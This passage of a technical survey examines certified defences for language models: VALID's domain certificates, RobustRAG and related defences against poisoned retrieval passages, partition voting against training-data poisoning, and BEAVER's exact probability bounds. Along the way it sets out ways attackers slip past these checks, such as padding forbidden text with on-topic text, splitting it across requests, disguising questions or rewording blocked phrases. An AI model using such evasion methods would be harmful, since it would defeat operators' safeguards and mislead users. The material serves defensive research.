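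A better proof would not fix the sum, because a system can return off-topic responses often even when each one is very unlikely. Suppose that some prompt makes L choose evenly among 16 off-topic tokens at each of the 20 positions. This gives 16²⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible responses, each with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. If the guide gives each of them probability 2⁻¹²⁰, they all just pass the test. The system then returns an off-topic response every time, although its domain certificate of 2⁻⁸⁰ correctly bounds the probability of each response.

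The certificate therefore gives a strong guarantee against an attacker who needs one exact text, such as a particular slogan for a screenshot, but a much weaker one against an attacker who wants advice on tax fraud and will accept any wording.

The same problem affects the paper's example of how to choose ε. An operator handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response per year from a set of off-topic texts. Emde and colleagues recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests per second make about 315 million per year, so a certificate of 10⁻⁹ limits any single text to an expected 0.3 appearances a year, even if every request is an attack. But if the set contains 10,000 texts, the limit for the whole set is 10⁻⁵ per request, or about 3,150 appearances a year. To meet the target, the operator would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. For a finite list, the operator could instead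 add up the individual atomic certificates, which gives a tighter limit if most of them are far below the largest. Neither calculation covers a text that differs from a listed one by a single word.

### What VALID changes in the copyright method

VALID adapts a method against copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model whose training data did not include a given copyrighted work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, its output distribution stays within k bits of the safe model's. In the strictest version, no response may be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model. Adding up over any collection E of responses then gives

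p(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(E|x).

This bound covers whole events, such as the output resembling the work in any way. To obtain safe models efficiently, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train a model on each half, so a work that appears only once is missing from one model's training set. Their rejection algorithm redraws until a response passes, which multiplies the bound by one over the acceptance rate. If half of the draws pass, k is 20 and the safe model would reproduce a passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the protected model reproduces it with probability at most 2⁻⁷⁹.

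VALID loses this event bound because its allowance, kN, grows with the length of the response. Emde and colleagues let it grow because a fixed allowance large enough for long on-topic answers would also let through short off-topic ones. In their illustration, L gives each on-topic token twice the guide's probability and each off-topic token ten times. The ratio for an on-topic answer is then 2²⁰ at 20 tokens and 2¹⁰⁰ at 100 tokens, but a limit per token separates on-topic from off-topic text at every length.

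For forbidden responses of N tokens, the event bound becomes 2^(kN)·T·G(F), where G(F) is the guide's total probability for the forbidden set F. In the example, G(F) is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, so the guide would write a forbidden response about once in a million attempts. But the allowance multiplies this by 2⁴⁰, which gives a bound of 2²⁰, far above the maximum possible probability of 1. The bound would be below 1 only if G(F) were below 2⁻⁴⁰, and an operator would have to draw more than a trillion responses from the guide to check that.

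Averaging over the whole response also allows on-topic text to compensate for off-topic text. Suppose an attacker asks for 100 tokens of ordinary medical advice followed by the 20-token response from the example, and L copies that response with certainty. If L's probability for the medical part exceeds the guide's by one bit per token, that part uses 100 bits, and the copied part uses 6 × 20 = 120 bits. The total of 220 is below the limit of 240, so the system returns a text that contains the forbidden response in full. The certificate for the 20-token response still holds, because the longer text counts as a different response.

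An attacker can also split a text across several requests. In the example, the bound for a four-token piece is 2⁸ × 2⁻²⁴, or one in 65,536. Getting five such pieces could take as few as about 330,000 requests, compared with more than 10²⁴ for the whole response at once. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a related objection to the copyright method. It proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying, and points out that the definition offers no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts.

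### Tests on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains.

| Domain | General model | Guide | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, sentences from an inference test, the Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 109 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
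| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion | 184 million | General-knowledge questions and answers |

They set k so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic responses. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic texts then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

Part of this comes from the length of the responses, which was 128 tokens in the first two domains. Even an unprotected model that gives each token a probability of one half gives such a response a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The certificate guarantees that no prompt can raise the probability above the bound, whereas a request to repeat the text could bring the probability close to 1 in an unprotected model.

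A domain certificate is harder to achieve because it depends on the worst text in the collection. On medical questions, the system reached ε = 10⁻⁵ while rejecting 15% of on-topic responses. For the news domain, Emde and colleagues replaced the maximum with the 99.99th percentile because the highest values came from meaningless strings, such as a repeated place name. That is reasonable if nobody would forbid such strings, but the resulting figure does not cover every text in the collection.

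The separation was weaker for text written by a model. With reference answers from the medical collections, one threshold rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of on-topic ones. For answers that Llama 3 generated, the paper reports how far L's probability for each off-topic answer, given its ordinary prompt, exceeds the certified bound. With T = 1, this probability exceeds the bound exactly when the system rejects the answer, so these figures also show how many off-topic answers pass. At the threshold that rejects 1% of on-topic answers, the median off-topic answer has a probability 10 orders of magnitude below its bound, so at least half of the off-topic answers pass. At least a tenth still pass when the threshold rejects 10% of on-topic answers, and fewer than a tenth pass when it rejects 20%.

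Allowing five draws instead of one roughly halves the share of on-topic requests that end in abstention for k above 2, while the bound increases only fivefold. A guide with 27 million parameters gave clearly worse certificates than the full-size guide, but one with 60 million came close to matching it. The guide could not replace the general model. On an artificial task of sorting characters, a model trained the same way as the guide, but on whole sequences, produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with over 91% for the general model.

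Emde and colleagues measured usefulness with PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. A question counted as correct only if the general model chose the right answer and VALID accepted the accompanying long answer from the dataset. The general model alone scored 73.4%. The score was 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰, roughly the level required in the once-a-year example.

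The results were much worse on medical and biological questions from the MMLU exam. Even with the threshold set for a certificate of ε = 1, which every system satisfies, the score was only 37.1%. At 10⁻¹⁰ it was 14.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because rejected answers count as wrong. The guide was trained on PubMedQA and gave many on-topic exam answers a low probability. Emde and colleagues expect that training it on similar questions would help.

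Most of the off-topic texts were also easy to tell apart from the domain. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) class film reviews and inference sentences as "far" from newsgroup posts. They detect off-topic text from a model's internal activity, without a certificate, and compare their detector with a likelihood ratio similar to VALID's. Detection was substantially harder when on-topic and off-topic texts came from the same dataset and differed only in subject or user intent. A bank's chatbot that must discuss accounts but not investments would face this harder case.

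### Short answers and disguised questions

The guide does not receive the prompt, so it cannot tell whether a response is on topic. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is on topic if the user asked "How often is a tax report due?" but off topic, and bad advice, if the user asked "How often should I shower?" The guide gives the response the same probability in both cases.

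They suggest fine-tuning the general model to give explicit answers, so that the word "shower" would appear in the response and lower the guide's probability. This should help with ordinary users, but an attacker can ask for a one-word answer, and the theorem does not ensure that the model will still answer in a full sentence.

Disguised questions exploit the same gap. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for models with a narrow job, embeds off-topic questions in role-play scenarios from the chatbot's own domain. It labels the possible answers as ticket types, claim categories or reason codes, and the model must reply with only the correct one. A response such as "Ticket type B" could be normal for a customer-service bot, so a guide trained on such text would be unlikely to give it a low probability.

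Giving the guide the prompt would solve this problem, but it would also let any user dictate off-topic output. The safe model of Vyas and colleagues receives the prompt, and they discuss the request "print the following text", followed by a copyrighted passage. The safe model would print the passage, so the bound allows the protected model to print it too. They consider this acceptable for copyright because the user already had the text, but a chatbot that must stay on topic should not print off-topic text even when the user supplies it.

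An attacker might still influence the guide indirectly by having the general model copy a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability. The theorem covers this case, but the bound for a response containing the string could be high. Emde and colleagues reply that an attacker sees only whether a response passed, not the guide's weights or probabilities. They add that a guide trained without instructions for building a bomb is very unlikely to assign a high probability to coherent ones.

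### Why topic is easier to certify than harm

Vocabulary and style reveal a text's topic, and even a small model can learn them from on-topic examples. Harm, however, often depends on a single word. The training data for a guide trained on cleaning advice would contain "bleach", "water" and "ammonia" many times. If the guide gave "water" a probability of 1/16 and "ammonia" 1/1,024 in the same sentence, the dangerous version would use only six more bits of the allowance. With k = 2, three extra tokens would increase the allowance by that amount.

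It is also unclear what to train the guide on. An operator can collect tax advice, but harmless text covers nearly every subject, and a guide trained on all of it would give a reasonable probability to most fluent writing. Emde and colleagues say their guides may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that VALID is probably "incapable of *aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it". A certified medical chatbot could therefore still recommend a dangerous dose.

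### Later methods with a reference model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) also uses a comparison with a trusted model, but applies it token by token instead of rejecting finished responses. At each step, the system mixes the next-token probabilities of a strong model and a safe one, staying as close to the strong model as a divergence budget allows. Any budget left from easy tokens carries over to later ones. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a strong one of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the strong model alone. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one.

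He and colleagues propose the method for any setting where a trusted model should constrain a more capable one, which would include staying on topic. Their main guarantee limits the average log-ratio between the two distributions, which is weaker than limiting it for every response. With an average budget of 10 bits, a set of responses with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the safe model could still reach about 10%. A 10-bit limit on every response would keep the set's probability to at most 2⁻⁹⁰, and they show that their method can also enforce this stricter limit. The total budget is again a per-token allowance multiplied by the maximum length.

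*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* retains the event bound by comparing several models. It draws a response from one of them at random and is more likely to accept it if even the models that assign it the lowest probabilities assign it a fair one. If it rejects R responses in a row, it abstains. For any set of unsafe responses, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where the operator chooses s. With R = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, the limit is one in 100,000. The bound holds without anyone defining the unsafe set or knowing which models are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that also tries to identify the unsafe models from the record of rejected draws.

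The bound applies to each prompt separately, so an attack that works on all the models defeats it. The system also needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same response. If two safe models out of three share 20% of their probability, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 35% for ten rounds. But for long text, even safe language models may share almost no probability, and the system would then abstain nearly every time. The experiments used random bit strings and generated images, not text.

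## Guarantees by voting over passages or training data

VALID's bound holds for anything a user might type, but many attackers instead tamper with material that the system reads or learns from, such as web pages from a search or examples in a training set. One defence is to split this material into isolated parts, get an answer from each, and take a vote. An attacker who controls a few parts then controls only a few votes, and counting the votes shows how much those few could change the result. This method needs no noise or confidence level.

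### Isolating each passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The AI summaries above web search results work this way, so anyone who can get a page into the results can get text into the model's input. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of corrupted passages on an undefended fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate of fooled answers was 36% with one corrupted passage, 54% with two and 72% with three. The 0.4% rate with none is a baseline, because the system adopted no planted falsehood in those cases.

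*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. The attacker knows the whole system and can inject up to k′ passages with any content at any position in the ranking, which pushes the lowest-ranked clean passages out of the results. In the main experiments, the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker injects one.

RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately. A malicious passage may contain false facts or an instruction to ignore all other text, but it never shares a prompt with a clean passage, so it can corrupt only one answer. For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote over the answers. If one of ten passages is malicious and the nine clean ones give an option a lead of more than one vote, the malicious passage cannot change the winner.

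### Combining free-text answers

A plain vote fails for free text because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different answers. Keyword aggregation avoids this by voting on words:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know".
2. The system extracts the keywords of each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
3. It discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold, which for short answers is a fifth of the number of answers given, and at most three.
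4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without the passages.

Suppose all ten passages produce an answer, so the threshold is two. The nine clean answers mention "Everest" eight times, "Nepal" twice, and "Himalayas" and "Tibet" once each. "Everest" and "Nepal" always survive, because an injected passage cannot lower their counts. "Fuji" never survives, because it appears in no clean answer and the attacker can raise its count only to one. The attacker can decide whether "Himalayas" and "Tibet" survive, so there are four possible sets of keywords. The certifier runs the model on all four and records the responses. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, the certifier stops without certifying the answer.

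The filter is weaker when few passages contain an answer. With four clean answers and one malicious one, the threshold is one fifth of five, which is one, so every keyword from the malicious passage reaches the final prompt. The published certification procedure can issue a false certificate in this case because it considers only keywords that occur in clean answers. The fix is to withhold the certificate whenever the attacker's passages could meet the threshold on their own.

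Extracting keywords loses much of the content of longer answers. For such answers, Xiang and colleagues use decoding aggregation, which votes on one token at a time. The model computes a separate next-token distribution from each passage, and the system adds them. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the system picks the leading token. Otherwise it picks the token the model would choose without any passages, which no attacker can influence through retrieval.

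A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one injected passage can shift the gap between two tokens by at most 1. With η = 4, a gap above 5 among the clean passages always yields the leading token, and a gap of 3 or less always yields the token chosen without passages. For gaps in between, the attacker can choose which of the two appears, so the certifier follows both continuations, producing a tree of possible responses. Every later token then has a certificate for each beginning that could precede it, which avoids the flaw in token-by-token certificates described earlier.

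The tree can grow to more than 1,000 responses. In a few experiments, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 and took the lowest score. The minimum over the whole tree may be lower, so those figures are estimates rather than certificates.

### A certified score

Both procedures produce a finite set containing every response the attacker could cause. The certified score τ of a question is the lowest score of any response in this set. Any scoring method can be used. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues give 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 if not. For biographies, GPT-3.5 compares the response with a reference text and gives a score from 0 to 100. The model always outputs its most likely token, so δ in the target statement is zero.

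The table shows results for Mistral-7B with ten passages, one of them injected. Each task has 100 questions, except for biographies, which have 50.

| Task | Aggregation | Score without attack | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 26% |
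| Natural Questions, short answers | Decoding | 62% | 29% |
| Biographies | Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Biographies | Decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

The undefended system scored 69% on short RealtimeQA questions, which concern recent news, so keyword aggregation did not reduce accuracy. The defence lowered scores more on biographies, where the undefended system scored 78.4. Answering took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence, because ten short prompts take much less time to process than ten long ones.

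Against two known attacks, keyword aggregation answered 72% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions correctly, nearly twice the certified 38%. Part of the difference is probably because these attacks are weaker than the certificate allows for. A malicious passage that fully controlled its own isolated answer could produce any of the keyword sets that the certifier considers. Xiang and colleagues also certify against an attacker who rewrites one of the ten original passages, possibly the best one, instead of displacing the last. Certified accuracy then falls from 38% to 28% on short-answer questions and from 71% to 59% on multiple choice.

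These percentages describe a benchmark, because computing τ requires the clean passages and the correct answer, and an operator handling a live question has neither. For multiple choice, the operator can use a partial substitute. If the winning answer leads by more than 2k′ votes among the passages received, and at most k′ of those passages are corrupted, the operator knows that clean passages would have produced the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

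### Questions that need several passages

Isolation assumes that one passage is enough to answer the question. If the question is where a film's director was born, and one passage names the director while another gives the birthplace, the model answers "I don't know" to each isolated prompt. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measured this loss on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining passages. Without any attack, RobustRAG lowered the accuracy of three models from 73% to 57%, 76% to 55% and 71% to 55%. On MS-MARCO, a collection of search questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of seven points to a gain of five.

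Larger groups of passages reduce the problem but leave fewer votes. With groups of three, ten passages make only four groups. Xiang and colleagues found that this removed a seven-point accuracy loss on RealtimeQA but lowered the certified score. They suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and answering each with RobustRAG.

Another option is to vote on which passages to trust, then give those to the model together so that its response can draw on several at once. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that voting on keywords or tokens inevitably loses information. Their system also gets an answer from each passage, but then uses a classifier to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages.

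The guarantee now depends on the classifier. If it never errs and fewer than half of the passages are malicious, the system keeps exactly the clean ones. The general theorem allows some errors, but it only guarantees that the chance of keeping a malicious passage approaches zero as the number of passages grows. It also requires the classifier to report false contradictions between clean answers at a rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of clean passages, or about 6% for eight clean passages and 3% for sixteen. The classifier that Shen and colleagues use is right on about 91% of ordinary text pairs and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures combine several kinds of error, but they give little reason to believe that the classifier meets this requirement.

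A malicious passage is also caught only if it contradicts the others. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must create such a contradiction, because it promotes an answer that the clean passages would not support. But a passage that gives the right answer and adds a dangerous tip may not contradict the other passages.

### A certificate for a shifted embedding

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) generates only one answer, to avoid the computation needed to generate one from every passage. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 groups of three, and represents each group by joining its passages' embeddings into one long vector. It then applies the rule from center smoothing: it finds the smallest ball around each group that contains more than half of all the groups, and picks the group whose ball is smallest. The model receives a weighted average of that group's three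 embeddings instead of the passages' text.

The certificate limits how far the chosen vector can turn. One replaced passage changes 21 of the 56 groups, so the certifier finds a ball that contains 50 of them. In the worst case, 29 remain, which is still a majority. As in practical center smoothing, the certified deviation is three times the radius of this ball. Distances here are angles, so they cannot exceed π radians, or 180 degrees. The average certified deviation under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model, the questions and the attack. Unrelated vectors are 90 degrees apart, so the larger values rule out very little.

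RobustRAG certifies a score for the response, while PRA-RAG certifies only the position of a vector that helps determine the model's input. No theorem connects the angle to the answer. The bound also does not apply directly to the model's input, because it covers the three embeddings joined end to end, while the model receives their weighted average.

The accuracy figures for PRA-RAG are therefore measurements. With one poisoned passage among eight, Vicuna-7B with PRA-RAG answered 68% of MS-MARCO questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. With RobustRAG, it answered 40% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 7%. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was slightly more accurate than PRA-RAG (66% compared with 63%) but gave the attacker's answer more often (12% compared with 1%). A response took about 6 seconds with PRA-RAG and 26 with RobustRAG. On HotpotQA without an attack, Tan and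 colleagues found that RobustRAG gained two points with Mistral-7B and lost eleven with Vicuna-7B, a less consistent penalty than Quan and colleagues found.

One of PRA-RAG's two assumptions is that more than half of the groups contain no poisoned passages. Eight passages form 56 groups of three. If one passage is poisoned, 35 groups are clean, but if two are poisoned, only 20 are. The method therefore tolerates one poisoned passage, whereas a simple majority vote over individual passages would tolerate three. Tan and colleagues also tested 20 passages with four poisoned, which violates the assumption for every group size they tried. No certificate covers those tests, although the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

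The other assumption is that groups with a poisoned passage lie apart from the clean majority. In describing the attacker, Tan and colleagues say they do not need this assumption, and the bound on the angle does hold without it. In their appendix, however, they assume it to show that the method selects a clean group, and they call it necessary for that purpose. Quan and colleagues rely on a similar condition for their filter, and note that false passages may not always satisfy it. Neither argument covers an attacker who can write a false passage whose embedding is close to those of the true ones.

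### Splitting the training data

Voting works the same way when the untrusted material is training data. Developers collect examples from the web, contractors and users, and an attacker may slip in some that teach a model to give harmful answers. Levine and Feizi introduced the basic defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, for classifiers in 2020. It divides the training set into separate shards, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. An altered example affects only the model trained on its shard. The certificate assumes the worst case, in which a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote.

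Targeted Partition Aggregation, which Ghitu and Wicker proposed in February 2026, extends this defence to generated text. Each certificate applies to one fixed prompt and holds for every training set that differs from the original in at most k examples. It does not cover jailbreaks or any other change to the prompt.

The models vote on each token, and all of them continue from the winning token. Suppose 100 models have begun an answer with "Clean the counter with bleach and", and the first row below shows their votes for the next token. The other rows show the attacker's best use of the altered shards.

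| Altered shards | "water" | "warm" | "rinse" | "ammonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| 3, to unseat "water" | 37 | 38 | 15 | 10 |
| 18, to elect "ammonia" | 29 | 28 | 15 | 28 |
| 19, to elect "ammonia" | 28 | 28 | 15 | 29 |

Each vote that moves from "water" to "warm" closes the gap by two, so three altered shards are enough to change the winner. The certificate for stability, the property that the output does not change at all, therefore covers at most two altered examples. Making "ammonia" win is much harder and takes 19 altered shards. The attacker has to take votes from "water" until it is level with "warm", then from both until "ammonia" is ahead of each. With 18 altered shards, "ammonia" has 28 votes and the other two share 57, so one of them still has at least 29.

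An attacker with between 3 and 18 altered examples can therefore change the answer but cannot produce "bleach and ammonia" at this point. This is validity, the property that the output does not become one of the listed harmful ones. (The formula printed in the proof gives 29 for this example, which is the final vote count of "ammonia". One has to subtract the ten votes it already had.)

### Sequences, phrases and several prompts

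Ghitu and Wicker certify that the first L tokens stay the same by taking the smallest certificate among the L positions. To produce a listed harmful phrase, an attacker has to win the vote at every position, each time with the earlier words of the phrase already in place. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number, which is safe but more cautious than necessary. If the three tokens of a phrase require 2, 19 and 4 altered shards, they use 2, but the attacker needs at least 19 because the same altered training set has to win all three votes.

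Voting on every token is slow because no model can continue until all the others have voted. In phrase-level voting, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on whole phrases. This divides the number of rounds by the phrase length but spreads the votes over more candidates. If each model had a 90% chance of following the same wording at each token, about 59% of them would agree on a five-token phrase and only 12% on a 20-token phrase.

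With phrases of five tokens, the later phrases were more stable than the first two. Ghitu and Wicker explain that the models often ended up giving stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information". The small amount of training data per shard made this more common. Part of the certified stability at these positions therefore comes from the models refusing to answer.

The last kind of certificate covers several prompts together. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a user who receives dangerous cleaning advice and asks "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the same altered training set also produces a harmful second answer. An optimization program looks for the choice of shards that breaks the most prompts at once. The resulting certificate limits how many prompts can fail but does not identify them, so someone worried about one particular prompt still needs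 the certificate for that prompt alone.

### Results and running costs

The main experiments used a public dataset of paired responses, in which people marked one response in each pair as preferable. Ghitu and Wicker split it into 20 shards and trained three small models, with one to four billion parameters, to favour the preferred responses. The listed harmful output for each prompt was the dataset's unsafe response. The table gives the share of prompts with a certified first token and the average certified length for the smallest model, OLMo-1B.

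| Altered examples | Stability, plain vote | Stability, run-off vote | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6%, 6.1 tokens | 100%, 8.1 tokens | 100%, 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2%, 1.4 tokens | 96.3%, 3.7 tokens | 99.1%, 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5%, 0.5 tokens | 62.0%, 0.8 tokens | 54.8%, 9.2 tokens |

The run-off column uses the rule from *Run-Off Election* (2023), in which the models vote a second time between the two leading candidates. Stability and validity lengths are not comparable. A stability length is the number of tokens in the actual response that cannot change. A validity length is how far into the listed unsafe response the certificate can still block the next token, assuming the model has already written everything before it. A validity length of 20 therefore does not mean that the first 20 tokens of the actual response are harmless.

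With five altered examples, validity holds for nearly all first tokens, but the plain vote keeps only 70% of them stable. With nine altered examples, the run-off vote certifies complete stability more often than the plain vote certifies validity, and the same is true for the other two models. Using a better voting rule can therefore help as much as certifying a weaker property.

The budgets are also small in absolute terms. With 20 shards, ten altered examples can give an attacker half of the votes, however large the dataset. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the training data with a known attack that makes a model mention a given company or topic. In the most affected case, the attack's effect fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the ensemble. No certificate covers that many altered examples. Each model in the ensemble also had only a twentieth of the single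 model's training steps, which may itself have weakened the attack.

The results for several prompts together are too high to be correct. For Gemma2-2B and nine altered examples, the reported share of safe first tokens rises from 26.2% for single prompts to 95.5% for batches of 100. But the single-prompt results show that seven altered shards are enough to break 34% of the prompts. A direct count of the possible votes shows that nine shards chosen at random would break any one of these prompts more than half of the time. Some set of nine must therefore break at least 17% of the prompts at once, so at most 83% can be safe. A likely cause is that the printed program lets the attacker use only those models that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof describes the opposite.

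More shards allow guarantees against attackers who alter more examples. For an agent that chooses which software tool to call, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. They counted every tool except the chosen one as harmful, so validity here means stability, and the certificate also protects wrong choices. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without this training.

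Running the 500 models one after another on one processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would stay the same. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median to 163 examples.

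Adding shards helps only up to a point, because each model learns from less data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that finer partitions always give more robustness. It is also pessimistic to assume that one bad example controls a whole model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues argue that treating the models as black boxes makes certificates overly conservative, so they calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. Their method is for classifiers and attacks that change only labels.

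### What a list of harmful outputs leaves out

This kind of validity certificate requires someone to list the harmful outputs in advance. For the listed outputs, it is stronger than VALID's certificate because it leaves no small probabilities that could add up. Each listed phrase either can or cannot win the vote when k examples are altered, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily weaken as the list grows from one phrase to 10,000.

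A phrase certificate covers only the exact wording on the list. If the list contains "bleach and ammonia", an attacker can aim for "bleach and warm ammonia" or "ammonia mixed with bleach". In the example with 100 models, altering three shards is enough to make "warm" win the vote, and the old certificate does not cover the vote that follows. The certificate also applies only to a particular place in the response, so the same phrase may appear two sentences later, after text that the attacker has changed.

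Ghitu and Wicker pay special attention to the first token, because many jailbreaks work by changing an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot help" to "Sure, I can help". Blocking "Sure" still allows "Certainly" and "Of course". An operator can block those too, but the longer list must still leave out openings that honest answers need.

Short outputs from a fixed menu avoid this problem, so the method suits tool calls better than conversation. RobustRAG avoids listing harmful outputs by requiring the response to contain the right answer, but someone then has to know that answer. Open-ended requests have no complete list of harmful outputs or right answers, so a certificate would need a judge that recognizes harm in any wording. A partition vote could use such a judge to label a full response from each model. The vote would then protect the majority label, but the operator would still have to choose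 a response to send, as with the smoothed chatbots described earlier.

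## BEAVER bounds a property's probability for one prompt

BEAVER certifies the model alone, whereas the defences described so far all add something to it, such as a vote, a filter or a second model. Wadhwa and colleagues published the program in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. It takes one prompt and one output predicate, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a response satisfies the predicate. The bounds have no confidence level, because the program adds up exact probabilities instead of estimating them from random samples.

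### The tree of partial responses

A model's possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and a response is finished when the model produces the token that marks its end. The probability of a partial response is the product of its token probabilities, as for a finished one. The whole tree is far too large to explore, so BEAVER grows only part of it. The tips of this partial tree form the frontier. Each round has four steps:

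1. Pick the unresolved partial response with the highest probability.
2. Expand it by running the model once, which gives the probability of every possible next token. One such run is a forward pass.
3. Classify each extended response. A finished response is satisfying if it passes the judge and violating if it fails. An unfinished response is unresolved, unless it already contains a violation that nothing can undo.
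4. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the satisfying responses, and the upper bound adds the total probability of the unresolved ones.

Suppose a model gives a short answer to a question about cleaning a kitchen counter, and the predicate is that the response does not contain the word "ammonia". In the table, each word is one token, and each probability is that of the whole response up to that point. For example, "Bleach" has a probability of 0.80 and "and" follows it half of the time, so "Bleach and" has a probability of 0.40.

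| Pass | Response expanded | Extensions | Satisfying | Violating | Unresolved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "Bleach" 0.80, "Vinegar" 0.10, "Ammonia" 0.04, other words 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 to 0.96 |
| 2 | "Bleach" | end 0.40, "and" 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| 3 | "Bleach and" | "water" 0.30, "ammonia" 0.08, other words 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.88 |
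| 4 | "Bleach and water" | end 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

After four passes, the probability that the model avoids "ammonia" is guaranteed to be between 70% and 88%. An operator who requires 90% can stop here, because further computation cannot raise the upper bound.

### Why the interval is always correct

Let S, V and U be the total probabilities of the satisfying, violating and unresolved tips, and let P be the true probability that a response satisfies the predicate. Every response passes through exactly one tip. All the responses counted in S satisfy the predicate, and none of those counted in V do. The responses that continue from unresolved tips have a total probability of at most U, and any share of them may satisfy the predicate, from none to all. Therefore

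S ≤ P ≤ S + U.

Expanding a tip only divides its probability among its extensions, so the argument holds after every pass. S never falls and S + U never rises, which means the operator can stop at any time with a valid interval.

The proof does not depend on the order of expansion, but the number of passes does. Resolving a tip narrows the interval by at most that tip's probability, so resolving the most probable tip can narrow it the most. Wadhwa and colleagues found that choosing tips at random in proportion to their probability took 1.4 times as many passes on code, and more than twice as many on toxicity, as always choosing the most probable tip. A rule that favours branches near known violations took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many.

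To save computation, the program drops the least likely next tokens at each expansion. It adds their probability to the upper bound, so the interval stays valid.

The proof also takes the model's probabilities as given, but the software that runs the model returns slightly different probabilities each time. Two identical runs assigned different categories to between three and six of 300 prompts. The program needs the full next-token distribution, so it cannot be used on a commercial model that returns only text.

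### Violations that no later token can undo

Once a response contains "ammonia", every continuation of it does too. The predicate "does not contain 'ammonia'" is therefore prefix-closed, meaning that if a response satisfies it, so does every prefix of that response. This lets BEAVER count a branch as violating as soon as the forbidden word appears. Otherwise, it would have to follow both "ammonia" branches to their ends. After four passes, their combined probability of 0.12 would still be unresolved, and the interval would be 0.70 to 1 instead of 0.70 to 0.88.

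The shortcut works only for responses that have already violated the property. A harmless beginning can still turn harmful, so the program has to follow satisfying responses to the end. This makes it easier to prove that a prompt is dangerous than that it is safe.

Many useful predicates are not prefix-closed. For example, "2024" is not a complete date, but it can become one. For such predicates, the first version of BEAVER used a weaker test on partial responses, which a response passes if some continuation of it could pass the original test. The revised version can also apply a test only to finished responses. It does this for leaked e-mail addresses, where a later token can turn one address into another, such as when "mail.co" becomes "mail.com".

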